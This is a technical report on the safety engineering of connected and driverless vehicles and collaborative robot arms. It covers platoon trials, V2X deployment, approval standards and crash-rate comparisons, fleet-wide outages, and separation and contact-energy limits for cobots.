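If the radio fails, the follower usually falls back on radar and increases its time gap. Widening the gap from 12 to 30 m takes 18 seconds if the follower drives 1 m/s slower than the car ahead. It could drop back faster, but hard braking would disturb the cars behind. To guarantee safety throughout this period, a designer has to start with a gap that is safe without radio, which gives up much of the benefit of the messages. Otherwise, safety depends on the leader not braking hard just after the radio fails.

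### Platoon trials

Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) tested unusually small gaps between cars in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*. The cars keep the same distance as they pull away, instead of letting it grow with speed, so that more of them can get through a green light. Each car receives messages only from the car directly ahead.

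This arrangement is not string stable. *On Disturbance Propagation in Vehicular Platoons with Different Communication Ranges* (2022) notes that it can be if the leader broadcasts to every car. Massow and colleagues decided against this because a car would have to identify a leader it cannot see, and more messages get lost when other vehicles are in between. They limit the length of the platoon instead. Each car adds one to the count it receives from the car ahead. A car whose count exceeds the limit switches to a constant time gap, which splits the platoon.

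On a former airfield in Berlin, a diesel car running the controller followed a hybrid car at a distance of 2.95 m while both accelerated to 30 km/h. Several hundred runs produced no critical situation. At the setting that kept the distance most precisely, the follower's peak acceleration command was 7.6% higher than the leader's. If the increase were the same for every following car, a platoon whose leader accelerates at 2 m/s² could have up to seven cars without the last one exceeding 3.3 m/s², which is near the top of the range for drivers in town.

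Another setting adds a very small time gap, which reduced the increase to 3.1% and would allow 17 cars. But when the diesel followed a petrol car that pulled away more abruptly, the same setting produced an increase of about 15%, which by the same calculation would limit the platoon to four cars. All these lengths are extrapolated from tests with a single automated follower.

The researchers avoided full braking for safety. In their hardest braking test, the leader slowed at 4 m/s², and they started with a larger gap as a precaution. With one setting, the follower stopped about 0.4 m closer than intended. At 30 km/h with a response time of 0.2 seconds, a gap of 2.95 m satisfies the RSS formula only if the follower can brake at 6.8 m/s² or more when the leader brakes at 8 m/s². Massow and colleagues had too few vehicles to test such differences in braking.

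Most trials at higher speeds have used lorries, which save fuel in each other's slipstream. *Reliable and Efficient Broadcast Routing Using Multipoint Relays Over VANET* (2022) recounts the early work of California's PATH programme, and *A Simple Cooperative Platooning Controller for Connected Vehicles* (2020) describes a test with three fully automated lorries. HelmUK was the first trial of lorry platoons on British roads.

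| Trial | Gap | Speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cars, PATH, 1994 | 4 m | Motorway speed | Followed by a public demonstration with eight cars in 1997 |
| Three lorries, PATH | 4 m | – | About 5% less fuel for the first lorry, 10–15% for the others |
| Three automated lorries | 10 m | 80 km/h | 14% less fuel |
| Three lorries, HelmUK, 2017–2022 | 12–24 m | 85 km/h | 0.5% less fuel than with ACC |
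| Two cars, Berlin, 2026 | 2.95 m | Up to 30 km/h | No critical situation in several hundred runs |

The HelmUK figures for gaps and fuel come from Transport News. The lorries had drivers and kept time gaps of 0.5 to 1 second. National Highways' *HelmUK final report* (2022) concludes that platooning was as safe as ACC if operators manage the risks from merging vehicles. To manage these risks, the platoon had to separate at many junctions, because a closely spaced line of lorries can block cars joining the motorway. According to Transport Engineer's *No near-term case for UK truck convoys*, the platoon was broken up 46.5% of the time, and catching up used almost all the fuel that platooning had saved.

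National Highways estimates that fuel savings could reach 2.5% to 4.1% on a road network designed for platoons. These figures are lower than in other trials partly because of the baseline, since lorries that follow each other with ACC may already save some fuel. *Cooperative Truck Platooning on Canadian Public Roads during a Winter Season* (2023) reports that up to seven lorries from different manufacturers drove as a platoon in real traffic in the European ENSEMBLE project.

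### Merging and crossing by agreement

Vehicles can also use radio to agree who goes first where lanes meet. Suppose the two cars at the motorway ramp are both travelling at 25 m/s, and one has to reach the merging point 1.2 seconds after the other. If they agree on this 200 m before the merging point, the second car can brake gently at 0.7 m/s² and arrive at 18.5 m/s. If it first detects the other car 75 m before that point, it has to brake at 3.4 m/s² and arrives at only 10.7 m/s, which is dangerously slow for joining a motorway.

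A common method is to form a virtual platoon, in which the cars agree on an order and each follows the one before it as if both were already in the same lane. They can use the same controller as an ordinary platoon. Agreeing on the order needs more care, because a lost message could leave two cars both planning to go first. Each car should therefore plan to give way until it receives confirmation.

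In 2004, Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone proposed a scheme in which cars reserve time in the area of a junction where their paths cross. A car sends its expected arrival time and speed to a computer at the junction, which simulates the crossing and grants the request if it does not conflict with an earlier reservation. A car without a reservation stops before the junction, so a lost request causes a delay rather than the new danger that losing contact creates in a close platoon. The scheme still needs a way to deal with a car that breaks down in the junction, and with pedestrians and drivers who cannot make reservations.

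These methods have had much less testing on roads than platoons have. Xu and colleagues obtained their roundabout and intersection results in simulation. In the 2016 Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge, university teams drove real cars on a closed Dutch motorway, where they merged two platoons and crossed a junction by exchanging messages. Public-road tests have been simpler. Massow and colleagues mention one in which cars drove in a platoon along a suburban road with a time gap of 0.6 seconds and communicated with the traffic lights, which still controlled who could cross.

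### How good the messages are

V2X radios typically broadcast a vehicle's position, speed and heading up to ten times a second. One type, cellular V2X (C-V2X), can send messages directly between vehicles without a mobile network. Under the design requirements set by the standards body 3GPP, the first version of C-V2X, called LTE-V2X, must be able to deliver safety messages within 100 ms, or within 20 ms for warnings just before a crash.

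If a message takes 0.1 seconds to arrive and the sender transmits ten times a second, the receiver's information is between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds old, and each lost message adds another 0.1 seconds. If one message in ten were lost at random, the receiver would miss three in a row about every two minutes. It can allow for these delays and losses with a reachable set.

On the road, message losses are not independent, and their rate depends on distance, obstructions and how many radios share the channel. A loss rate measured on an empty test track is therefore a poor predictor of losses at a busy junction, where the messages matter most. In their work on platoon trials, Massow and colleagues leave compensation for lost messages to future work and note that antenna quality will vary among retrofitted cars. No single measured latency or loss rate can therefore serve as the fixed bound that the proofs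 require.

### Deployment in 2026

China has built much of the roadside equipment but has few cars that can use it. 范 (2026) reports in *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* that the country had more than 11,000 roadside units by early 2026, and that 20 pilot cities had installed roadside sensors and radios. In the first half of the year, 344,000 new passenger cars left the factory with C-V2X as standard equipment, 4.03% of the market. An executive at a C-V2X supplier told 范 that some carmakers do not want to pay for it because a large screen attracts more buyers.

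Regulation may change this. A draft Chinese standard published for comment in July 2026 would require LTE-V2X in all new commercial coaches and lorries starting 25 months after the standard takes effect. An unnamed industry source told 范 that work on a wider requirement for vehicles had begun. The 2027 version of China's new-car safety rating will have six C-V2X tests instead of three, including one with a crossing vehicle hidden from view.

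The United States has a national deployment plan. European policy used to support only an older, Wi-Fi-based radio but is now neutral between technologies. 范 reports that Audi, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen have chosen C-V2X for their next step. C-V2X and the Wi-Fi-based radio cannot exchange messages directly. India plans to require C-V2X in all new motor vehicles from October 2028, which 范 says would make it the first country with a large-scale mandate.

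### Do driverless vehicles depend on V2X?

V2X appears to be optional for commercial driverless vehicles. A driverless car that needed messages to avoid collisions could not drive in ordinary traffic, because most of the vehicles around it send none. Even in China, about 96% of new passenger cars in early 2026 lacked factory-fitted C-V2X, and most pedestrians and cyclists carry no such radio. The three robotaxis in the Austin standoff could not exchange messages.

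Koopman and colleagues add that cars should not depend on messages because messages may be wrong or missing. They suggest using messages only to help a car determine which conditions it is in. For example, a message about ice around the next bend could make a car slow down before its own sensors detect the ice. If the message never arrives, the car must still be able to stop within the distance it can see.

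Messages that allow a car to drive less cautiously need much stronger evidence. A platoon with a 3 m gap depends on such messages. A robotaxi's announcement that it is about to reverse doesn't require other cars to relax their own precautions. If the other cars in Austin had missed such an announcement, their own sensors would still have prevented a collision, and the standoff would only have lasted longer.

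## How driverless fleets are approved, and their record on the road

A rule for following distances protects a driverless car only if its sensors detect the car ahead and its brakes are as strong as assumed. An operator that wants to remove the driver must therefore argue that the whole vehicle is safe enough, including the parts that no theorem covers. Operators usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

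### Building the argument

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, listing what could go wrong, how often, and how badly it could hurt someone. They also define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle may drive, such as particular streets, speeds and weather. A narrow domain removes many hazards. For example, a company that operates only where it hardly ever snows does not have to show that its cars can drive on snow. If a car leaves its domain or detects a serious fault, it must reach a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping at the roadside or, if that is impossible, in its lane.

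Engineers then test the car in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads with a safety driver. A simulator can replay a rare event thousands of times with small changes, but the accuracy of its results depends on how well it models sensors and people. Track tests show whether real brakes and sensors behave as they do in the simulator, and road tests reveal situations that nobody anticipated. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, compares its software's collision avoidance with a model of a driver who is sober and always watching the danger.

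Suppose an operator wants to show that its car can stop for a child who runs out from between parked cars. If the car passes parked cars at 8 m/s, reacts within 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², it needs 6.2 m to stop. The safety case must include evidence for the speed, reaction time and braking, and explain why the remaining risk to children who appear closer than 6.2 m is acceptable. After release, the operator checks the same numbers against records from the fleet. If the records show that wet leaves reduce braking to 5 m/s², the car needs 8 m to stop, and the operator has to lower the speed or withdraw the claim.

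Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a software version is ready for release. Its crash statistics serve as a check afterwards.

### ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed brake controller or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 means that drivers can hardly ever prevent harm). The sum of the three ratings determines the integrity level. A sum of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, which has the strictest requirements for design and testing. Removing the driver can raise the level. A fault with severity 3 and exposure 4 is level B if almost any driver could handle it, but level D if nobody on board can.

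A car can also be dangerous when every part works as designed. For example, low sun may dazzle a camera, or the software may not recognise a person carrying a large mirror. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, along with foreseeable misuse. Engineers must look for the conditions that trigger them, reduce the risk from those they find, and give evidence that few dangerous situations remain undiscovered. This last task continues after release. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo's cars, by then in 15 American cities, kept encountering situations they weren't prepared to handle.

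UL 4600 covers the safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists topics the case must address, and requires an independent assessment. Operators must also track measurements that would show if an assumption in the case was wrong. The standard sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles, so two companies can both follow it and accept different levels of risk.

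### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the main requirements: a safety management system at the manufacturer, validation by virtual, track and road tests, a safety case for the entire driving task, and monitoring and reporting after release. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) adds that safety management must be audited and vehicles must store data about automated driving.

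The manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the regulation does not prescribe a single performance metric. This lets the rules cover very different vehicles, but much depends on how strictly each authority judges the evidence.

The forum passed the same requirements twice because its members belong to two treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, countries accept one another's approvals, so a vehicle approved in one can be sold in the others without further checks. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the version under this agreement should enter into force in January 2027, so no vehicle has been approved under it yet. It will be UN Regulation 185, which covers vehicles including cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).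 The United States, Canada and China are not parties to the 1958 agreement. They endorsed the version under the other treaty, which each country has to turn into its own rules.

The international motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of a framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

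### National and state rules

The United States has no federal driving test for software. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, can investigate defects and require recalls. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but not the distance those vehicles drive.

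States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads. California requires permits for testing, for deployment and for carrying paying passengers. Texas required very little until a 2025 law required state authorization for commercial driverless services. Companies declare that their vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition, and the state can suspend an authorization. *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, June 2026) reported that, after robotaxis blocked first responders, new regulations would require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets.

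Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires driverless vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver meets. A company needs authorization for the vehicle and, if nobody on board is in charge, an operator needs a licence to run it. The government planned to offer special permits for pilot services from spring 2026 and to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

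China is writing a mandatory national standard with more detailed technical requirements than the UN rules. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), the standard will cover Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves without supervision under set conditions, and Level 3 vehicles, which still need a person ready to take over. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026) reports that the draft, which included standardized test scenarios, was complete and awaiting approval by late June 2026.

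### Crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with those of average human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
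|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes, where average drivers would have had about 58. The human figures come from police records, weighted towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. People do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

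The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, which include many incidents too trivial for a person to report, and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, they judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars.

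Over about 50 million miles, driverless vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. That rate is 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The rate of crashes with injuries is 81% lower.

The judgement about reporting is subjective, but it can be checked against another field in the federal data, which records whether the police were involved. Based on the percentages that Teoh and colleagues give, the police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, including some that the researchers had excluded as too minor. Counting crashes by police involvement would therefore have given a total only slightly higher than 159.

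The choice of comparison area matters more. These are the two human benchmarks for injury crashes, per million miles:

| City | Waymo's benchmark | IIHS's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains almost all of the difference between its benchmark and the IIHS benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times as high after allowing for that correction, probably mainly because IIHS used the whole urban area, suburbs included, while Waymo gave most weight to the dense streets where its cars spend their time. Measured against the IIHS benchmark with the same correction, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be about 64% instead of 90%. Waymo's weighting is reasonable, but the size of the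 benefit in San Francisco depends heavily on it.

Insurance claims don't depend on what people tell the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for the overall driving population. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so better equipment in newer cars explains little of the gap.

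### Objections to the comparisons

The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues defend comparing driverless fleets with this average because it reflects how people really drive, but add that a fleet with a lower crash rate is not necessarily safe. Researchers cannot easily calculate a crash rate for alert, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive in each city. Waymo's benchmark also makes no adjustment for the time of day.

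Many driverless cars are empty, so there are fewer people to injure in a crash. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had no one on board. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect in crashes from 2021 to 2024, using reports from all operators. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the crashes of human-driven cars. Among driverless crashes with passengers on board, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

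*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026 and that nearly half of its miles still carried no passenger. An empty car puts fewer people at risk per mile, but it adds traffic that a private car would not.

Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes among Waymo's driverless cars over 50 million miles. At the human rate in the same areas, that distance would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with a 33% chance of none.

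Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for these calculations, so crash rates for its American competitors are unknown, and Waymo's results do not apply to them. Because of the missing mileage, Jang compares types of crash instead of rates. Single-vehicle crashes and collisions in which one car turns across another's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones.

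In the more severe rear-end crashes, another vehicle hit the driverless car far more often than the reverse. For every 100 such crashes, there were about 12 in which the driverless car ran into the vehicle ahead. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars were struck from behind 40% less often per mile than human drivers' cars, which suggests that abrupt braking by driverless cars does not explain the imbalance. However, the IIHS data included only 13 cases, so the difference could be due to chance.

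Jang also found problems in the federal data. Operators record driverless operation in different ways, so a researcher who selects the obvious code gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. Tow-aways are also a poor measure of severity. The reports list 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did, probably because operators collect any car that cannot resume driving by itself. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location, since reading every report by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

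### Failures of a whole fleet

Crash rates count each car's crashes separately, so they don't measure the risk of many cars failing together. Suppose each of 1,000 cars breaks down once in 10,000 hours and takes half an hour to recover. If the breakdowns are independent, an average of 0.05 cars are out of action at any moment. If the breakdowns all come from one shared server that fails once in 10,000 hours, the average is the same, but all 1,000 cars stop at once.

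On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Videos showed Waymo cars stopped at unlit traffic lights, some in the middle of the junction, forcing other drivers to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025).

In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm this choice. In one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals. So many asked for confirmation in a short time that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Waymo does not state how many cars got stuck or for how long.

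Asking for confirmation is a form of remote assistance, in which a person answers a question or suggests a path while the car's software keeps control. In remote driving, a person operates the steering and brakes over the network. The federal crash data use the same code for both.

A queue for assistance can grow quickly. If 1,000 cars each reach an unlit signal every five minutes and request help at one in ten, they make 20 requests a minute. Ten assistants can keep up if each request takes 30 seconds to answer. With four assistants, about 110 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and a new request takes nearly 14 minutes to reach an assistant. Four would be plenty on an ordinary day, when cars need help at different times and for different reasons.

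Waymo's main fix was to send its cars information about power cuts so that they cross intersections more decisively. It had introduced the requests for human confirmation early on, out of caution, and said it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. Fewer requests shorten queues but also remove a human check in unusual conditions, so the safety case needs new evidence that the cars make the right choice alone.

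A smaller stoppage had occurred in San Francisco in August 2023, when about ten cars belonging to Cruise, a rival company that has since closed, blocked streets in the North Beach district. Cruise blamed a mobile network overloaded by a music festival.

The stoppage in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026 was more dangerous. At least 100 Baidu Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the road, and police blamed a system failure, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides. Police recorded no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of robotaxis that other vehicles had hit from behind.

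Passengers had trouble reaching help. One told City News Service, in *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, that he sat in a car on the Third Ring Road for nearly two hours while lorries sped past, and that his calls from the car's screen kept cutting off.

Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that the suspected failure triggered safety stops. If so, the cars carried out their backup manoeuvre as designed. Stopping in lane after a fault is reasonable on a quiet street but poor on a fast ring road, and worse when a hundred cars do it at once. The proofs for braking fallbacks assume that a stationary vehicle is safe, which is true only if the vehicles behind it can also stop.

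Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) blames such failures on the cars' dependence on central cloud systems. Robotaxis can avoid collisions without V2X messages from other vehicles, but they may need a connection to their operator to keep moving. China later suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

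### Blocked ambulances and tests for fleets

A stationary robotaxi can cause harm without a collision. In early March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge (2026) notes that such incidents rarely appear in the data Waymo must report to the federal government, so the crash rates do not count them either.

Some rules now deal with this directly. Texas requires emergency response plans. From July 2026, a California law requires operators to direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of a message from emergency officials. The California law would help in a fire or a shooting, but only if the cars still have a connection and can move, so it would not have cleared the ring roads in Wuhan.

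Approval rules mostly require tests of one vehicle at a time. The virtual, track and road tests in the UN rules cover how a driving system handles surrounding traffic. The audit of the manufacturer's safety management and the reports after release can cover problems across a fleet, but the reports come only once the cars are on the road. ISO 26262 requires engineers to look for a single cause that could disable several parts of one vehicle, but not for one that could disable several vehicles. British operator licences and the Texas and California rules apply to the company that runs the fleet. None of the requirements described here makes a company demonstrate before launch what happens when hundreds of its cars lose their connection or request help at once.

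American engineering professors Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings called for further permits once a fleet exceeds a certain size, so that operators must show they can handle large failures. Koopman called the San Francisco power cut a warning shot and said an earthquake would have been a real problem, Reuters reports in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025).

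Much of this test could run in simulation. An operator could cut the connection to 1,000 simulated cars in rush hour, then count how many stop in a traffic lane and measure how long an ambulance needs to get past them. In a second run, the operator could switch off every traffic light and measure the longest wait for remote assistance with the number of staff actually on duty. A full test would also need cars from rival companies, which may respond differently to the same power cut and may block one another, as happened in the Austin standoff.

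## Collaborative arms and mobile robots in factories and warehouses

A factory has far more control over its robots' surroundings than a robotaxi company has over a street. It can fence off the machines, fix their routes and train everyone who goes near them. Most industrial robots still work behind a fence and stop when someone opens the gate. Collaborative arms often have no fence, so a person may come within reach at any moment.

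There are two main ways to protect that person. In speed and separation monitoring, the arm slows down or stops before the person can reach it. In power and force limiting, the arm may touch the person, but not hard enough to cause harm.

### How far away a person must be

For speed and separation monitoring, the required distance is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z.

Here v_h is the speed at which the person approaches the arm, and v_r is the speed at which the arm approaches the person. T_r is the time the sensors and controller take to react, and T_s and S_s are the time and distance the arm then takes to stop. C allows for a hand that gets past the edge of the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions.

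Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 m/s, the usual assumption in the standards, while the arm moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then stops in 0.3 seconds. The person covers 0.64 m in those 0.4 seconds, while the arm covers 0.1 m before it starts to brake and 0.15 m while braking. With 0.3 m for C and Z together, the required distance is 1.19 m.

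The formula resembles the RSS rule for following distance, except that the person never brakes. Slowing the arm reduces the room it needs, but only to a limited extent. The table assumes that the arm always brakes at the same rate.

| Speed of the arm | Stopping time | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.3 s | 1.19 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.79 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.075 s | 0.61 m |
| Almost zero | Almost zero | 0.46 m |

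With these values, the arm must stay still while anyone is within 0.46 m, so it could not hand a person a part.

As with RSS, the calculated distance depends heavily on the inputs. Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, calculate only 0.35 m for a table-top cell, partly because they assume that a hand approaches at no more than 0.8 m/s. At 1.6 m/s, the same calculation gives 0.53 m.

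Factories usually size the protected zone for a person who could be anywhere. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and Sompura, 2026) instead fits the zone to camera recordings of where operators stood over several shifts. In two working cells at two companies, the zone shrank by about 17% and productivity rose by 9%. The method only proposes a zone, which people review as part of the risk assessment. That review matters because a cleaner or visitor might go somewhere the recorded operators did not.

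### A barrier filter for the separation distance

A standard monitor may assume that a person is approaching at 1.6 m/s even if they are standing still. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use the person's measured speed and acceleration instead. Their margin is

h = d_min − C,

where d_min is the smallest distance that would occur if the arm began its worst-case stop now. This is the same idea as the backup manoeuvre for the robot and the wall. Here C is 0.25 m and covers all errors, the reaction time is 0.15 seconds and the arm brakes at 2.5 m/s².

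If a person stands still 0.5 m from the arm, the standard monitor limits the arm's approach to about 0.01 m/s. Under the new margin, the arm remains in the safe set at 0.8 m/s. Parma and colleagues compared the controllers in simulations of 15,000 seconds, using the same recorded human movements.

| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|---|
| Standard monitor | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier, arm may leave its path freely | 994 | 63% |
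| Barrier, arm slows down and stays near its path | 789 | 93% |

Part of the gain comes from a weaker assumption about people. An arm moving at 0.8 m/s needs 0.47 seconds to stop. If the person standing 0.5 m away suddenly stepped forward at 1.6 m/s, they would cover 0.75 m in that time and meet the arm while it was still moving.

Tests on a real UR10e arm exposed this weakness. When someone moved quickly towards the arm, h sometimes became negative, and the arm kept approaching for a moment before it could reverse. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger C, which would undo some of the improvement. The solver also missed its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of control steps, about once every eight minutes, and the arm then repeated its previous command.

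### When the arm may touch someone

Power and force limiting lets people and robot arms work closer together than any separation rule allows. The limits depend on which part of the body is hit. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) takes the following energy limits for blunt contact from the final draft of ISO 10218-2, the standard for robot installations. The last column gives the speed at which a robot arm with an effective mass of 4.3 kg would reach each limit on impact. That mass is about the value for the robot arm in one of the paper's tests.

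| Body part | Energy limit | Speed of the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Hand | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Forearm | 1.3 J | 0.78 m/s |
| Chest | 1.6 J | 0.86 m/s |

The draft also has a simpler rule, which treats any contact with a blunt robot below 0.25 m/s as safe. At that speed, the arm in the table carries 0.13 J, which exceeds the limit for the face. Thumm and colleagues object that the rule fails for heavy robots.

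Contact is much more dangerous when the person cannot move away, as when the arm crushes a hand against a table. For a tool with an edge, Thumm and colleagues allow 0.375 J on a free hand but only 0.02 J on a trapped one. A controller that cannot distinguish the two cases must always assume the hand is trapped.

Their safety filter makes this distinction at every control step. It computes the reachable set of each part of the person's body, assuming speeds of up to 1.6 m/s, and the space the arm will sweep through if it takes one more step and then stops. If the two overlap, contact is possible. The filter rules out trapping if the gap between the arm and the nearest fixed surface is wider than the body part, or if the arm is moving away from that surface. It then checks the arm's energy against the limit for that type of contact. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last stopping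 motion that passed the check.

To measure how much protection slowed the arm, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, while the arm was switched off. They then simulated the arm among the recorded people and calculated how much of its planned movement a blunt arm completed, compared with an arm that had no protection.

| Rule | Movement completed |
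|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 7% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 39% |
| Stop at the last moment that still prevents contact | 59% |
| Energy limits, every contact treated as trapping | 82% |
| Energy limits, with free and trapped contacts distinguished | 93% |

On the real arm, the last rule reached 94% and the last-moment stop reached 56%. Thumm and colleagues also drove the arm into a force gauge that imitated five body parts, using four tool shapes and repeating each combination five times. None of the 100 impacts exceeded its limit.

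The guarantee requires tracking the person's position to within a known error and delay, which a motion-capture system did. It also assumes that nobody moves into the arm in a way that adds to the impact. The energy check covers only the peak force at the start of a contact, so a force sensor on the arm had to be used to limit the sustained squeeze that follows.

### ISO 10218:2025

The rules for both methods used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016. According to OSHwiki, the online encyclopedia of the EU's workplace safety agency, ISO added these rules to its standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, when it revised that standard in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 its installation and use. According to the machine safety consultancy IBF Solutions, Part 2 lists three types of collaboration: the two described above and hand-guided control, in which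 a person leads the arm by hand.

The new edition also divides robots into two classes. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard usually need only performance level b for their safety controls, which allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours on average. All other robots must meet stricter requirements. Level d, a common requirement for industrial safety functions, allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. A controller built to that level could repeat an old command after missing a deadline only if its designers had shown that this was safe. According to The Robot Report, Part 1 now also covers cybersecurity where it affects safety.

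A force-limited arm is not safe if it holds a knife. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that Part 2 therefore covers the application and the whole cell, including the tool, parts, intended use and safeguards. Placement can also make an arm dangerous. A safety specialist quoted in Automation World's *Assessing Cobot Safety* finds that companies often overlook trapping hazards because they take "collaborative" to mean that the arm is safe.

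### Two arms and one person

A second arm creates hazards that neither arm poses alone. Suppose two arms approach each other at 0.25 m/s each, with a person's forearm between them. The gap closes at 0.5 m/s, so if it starts at 0.5 m and the forearm is 0.1 m thick, the arms trap the forearm after 0.8 seconds. Assessing each arm separately would miss this hazard because, with no wall or table nearby, each assessment would assume that the forearm could move away on contact.

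Preventing two arms from trapping a person between them is a coupling constraint, because whether the gap closes depends on the commands of both arms. The filter of Thumm and colleagues already checks whether two links of the same arm could trap someone. The same check would work for links of different arms, but the filter's model includes only one robot and fixed surroundings.

The separation distances required around neighbouring arms can also overlap. If two arms must each stay at least 1.19 m from people and their nearest parts are 2 m apart, a person standing anywhere between them is too close to at least one. A filter that moves one arm away from the person may push it towards the other arm.

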